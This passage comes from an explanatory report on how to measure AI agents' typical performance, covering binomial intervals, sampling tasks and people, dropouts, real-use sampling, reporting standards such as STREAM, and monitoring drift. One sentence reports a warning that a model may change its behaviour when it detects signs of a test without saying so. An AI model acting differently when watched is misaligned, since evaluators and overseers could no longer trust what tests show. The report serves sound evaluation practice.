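Suppose the insurer's agent handles 20 requests without a mistake. If its failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n. If we call anything less likely than that surprising, 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15 per cent (14 by the exact calculation). The usual formula misses this uncertainty because it gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures.

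This rule also assumes that each run uses a separately drawn task. Under that assumption, a thousand runs without a failure suggests a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. If the runs were instead 100 on each of ten randomly drawn tasks, the agent could still fail every time on a quarter of all the tasks it will meet, because ten random tasks would miss that quarter about one time in 18.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are generally far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Exact binomial intervals are safer when each result is an independent success or failure. If six people out of ten solve a puzzle, the standard error is about 15 points and the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 26 to 88 per cent, so the result could come from a puzzle that most people fail or one that nearly everyone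 can solve. An evaluator would need about 96 people to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

### People are a sample too

Giving the same ten people more tasks makes an estimate of typical performance more precise only up to a point. Suppose people solve 60 per cent of tasks on average, and success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points between people and 30 between tasks. If ten people each try the same 100 tasks, the standard error of the average is about 5.7 points. Using 1,000 tasks would reduce it only to 4.8, because the ten people may be better or worse than most. Recruiting 40 people for the original 100 tasks would reduce it to 3.9.

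An evaluation can also sample many people but too few tasks. Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots had 1,298 participants but only ten medical scenarios, so it measured variation across people much more precisely than variation across illnesses.

A random sample of people stops being random once some of them leave. If 100 people enrol in a trial, 80 finish and 60 of those succeed, the success rate among finishers is 75 per cent. For everyone who enrolled, it could be from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on how the missing 20 would have done. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to register their reasons for excluding people, interview those who leave and compare withdrawals between conditions. It also calls for a diagram showing how many people entered and left at each stage. For METR's second programming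 trial, the diagram would also need to show the people who never enrolled because they refused to work without AI.

Pay affects both who takes part and how hard they try. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, gives a model example of a human baseline in which experts earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. That makes sense in a safety test, where experts who didn't try hard would make an AI model look more dangerous by comparison. To measure typical performance, an evaluator should pay roughly the normal rate for the work and, as the FDA recommends for clinics, fit the test into an ordinary day.

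People work harder when they know somebody is watching, as the students looking up prices did. The International Network warns that an AI model's behaviour may also shift when its input contains signs of a test, and that the model may detect those signs without mentioning them. Evaluators can make a test more like ordinary use by removing obvious signs, such as invented company names, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

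### Taking the sample from real use

Evaluators who write their own tasks have to guess what users will ask. NIST's ARIA programme gets closer to real use with field tests, in which testers use a system in realistic scenarios (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). Tasks drawn from a company's own records are closer still, but they create several new problems.

The first decision is whether to sample users or requests. A company might have 90 customers who each make one request a week, with a 50 per cent success rate, and ten experienced brokers who each make 90, with an 80 per cent success rate. A randomly chosen request succeeds 77 per cent of the time, but the average success rate across users is 53 per cent. The company could use the higher figure to plan its workload, but that figure would badly mislead a new customer.

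Records also reflect what users have learned to avoid. If an agent keeps getting tax questions wrong, customers will stop asking them, and its recorded success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't improved. OpenAI's figures for research tasks have the same weakness, since its researchers choose which tasks to hand over.

Protecting privacy makes the sample less representative. If the company studies only the conversations of people who consent, it will probably miss many about illness, debt or divorce. It can check for this by comparing people who consent with those who don't, using facts it already holds, such as policy type and conversation length. Deleting names does not always protect people, because a rare illness and a small town may together identify someone. Staff can write fictional requests that resemble the real ones, but they may leave out the confusing details that made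 the real ones hard.

The records may not show whether an answer was right. User satisfaction is weak evidence that it was, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so somebody qualified has to grade a random sample. A recorded conversation also can't simply be replayed with a new model, because the user's second message was a reply to the old model's answer.

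The insurer could avoid some of these problems by testing the agent on real requests without sending its answers. For a month, staff would answer customers as usual while the agent drafted answers to a random sample of the same requests. Customers could not steer away from the agent's weaknesses because they would not be using it, and a bad draft would harm nobody. The main drawback is that the agent would never get a reply to its own questions, so this works best for requests that need only one answer. For longer conversations, the insurer would need a small live trial with customers who know they are talking to an AI system.

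### What to publish

Suppose the insurer tests an agent like the patchy one on 100 requests, with five runs of each. Its report could be as short as this:

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Typical result | 70% of runs correct (95% interval 63 to 77) |
| Best of five | At least one correct run on 96% of requests |
| All five | Every run correct on 51% of requests |
| Worst failure | Paid a claim to the wrong person |
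| Cost of use | $1.40 per run, or $2.00 per correct answer |
| Cost of the test | $700, plus staff time for grading |
| Help | The company's standard instructions and claims database, with no staff intervention |
| Runs left out | None; 12 runs crashed and count as failures |

Leaving out unfinished runs can inflate the success rate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42 per cent of agent configurations finished the task on some repeated runs but not on others. If 30 per cent of runs never finish and 80 per cent of the rest succeed, the success rate over all runs is 56 per cent, but an evaluator who drops the unfinished runs will report 80 per cent.

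Evaluators should report the cost of testing an agent separately from the cost of using it, as *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends, because the company pays for the test once and for the agent every day. The paper also warns that tasks chosen to separate good agents from bad ones may misrepresent what ordinary work costs.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most detailed list of what a report should contain, with 28 criteria in six groups. Evaluators should give the mean score, the maximum or both, justify the choice, and state the uncertainty and the number of runs. They should describe the prompts, tools and limits on computation, and give results under other conditions or say they didn't test any. For human baselines, they should also report the time allowed and what motivated the participants to do well. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can inspect it and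 vouch for it in the report.

An invented example in STREAM shows why a score must be reported with its test conditions. One model averages 47 per cent in the standard test and 53 per cent with a better harness. It reaches 64 per cent when it also gets more computation and only the best of five answers counts. STREAM emphasises the highest scores because it concerns dangerous capabilities. A report on typical performance also needs the lowest scores, because customers will get those results too.

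In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarise, at least one report met the requirement at least partly. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. Those seven included a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

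Readers can miss real progress if a report doesn't explain how a test's format affects the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59 per cent on a virology test. It said that each question had a single correct choice but didn't explain how this format might affect the results. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which a model must pick out every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

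### Long tasks and moving targets

Sampling typical performance can be expensive. If an agent takes two days and $300 to attempt a task, five runs on each of 100 tasks will cost $150,000. But an evaluator with only $6,000 can still run 20 different tasks once each. For the patchy agent, that gives a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 17 for five runs on each of four tasks, which would cost the same. Ten points is imprecise, but it's enough to distinguish an agent that usually succeeds from one that rarely does.

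The easiest option, one run of one impressive task, is a very poor guide to typical performance. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, ran one model three times on the same long workflow from the same starting point. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.679. Results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications.

Evaluators can sometimes save money by using part of an existing test, but the share they need varies from test to test. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks would have been enough to compare agents soundly. One test needed 15 per cent of its tasks, tau-bench needed 25 per cent and another needed 90 per cent. For a fourth test, even 95 per cent left too many comparisons undecided.

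Evaluators can also save runs by concentrating them on tasks where failures have already appeared. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tried this by replaying 824 recorded runs of airline tasks, and cut the share of the budget used on tasks with no failures from 34 to 2.8 per cent. This is an excellent way to find failures, but the failure rate in such a sample greatly overstates how often the agent fails in ordinary use unless the evaluator weights the tasks back to their usual shares.

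The other objection is that typical use changes before studies are finished. The trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026 used models from 2024. The models' error rates went out of date quickly, but people may still leave out the same symptoms when they describe an illness to a newer chatbot. A study that records the source of each failure will therefore stay useful longer than one that reports only a final score.

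If the mix of requests changes but the agent doesn't, the insurer can update its estimate without any new runs. The agent that handled 80 per cent of routine requests and 40 per cent of disputes had a typical success rate of 76 per cent when disputes were a tenth of the work. If a storm raises disputes to half of the work, the rate falls to 60 per cent. The insurer needs new runs if the disputes themselves become harder or the developer replaces the model.

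To detect changes like those, the company could draw 100 new requests every month and run each one once. Each month's figure would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a change between two months would have to be at least about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance variation. If the developer still offers the old model when a new one arrives, the company can detect smaller differences by running both on the same requests.
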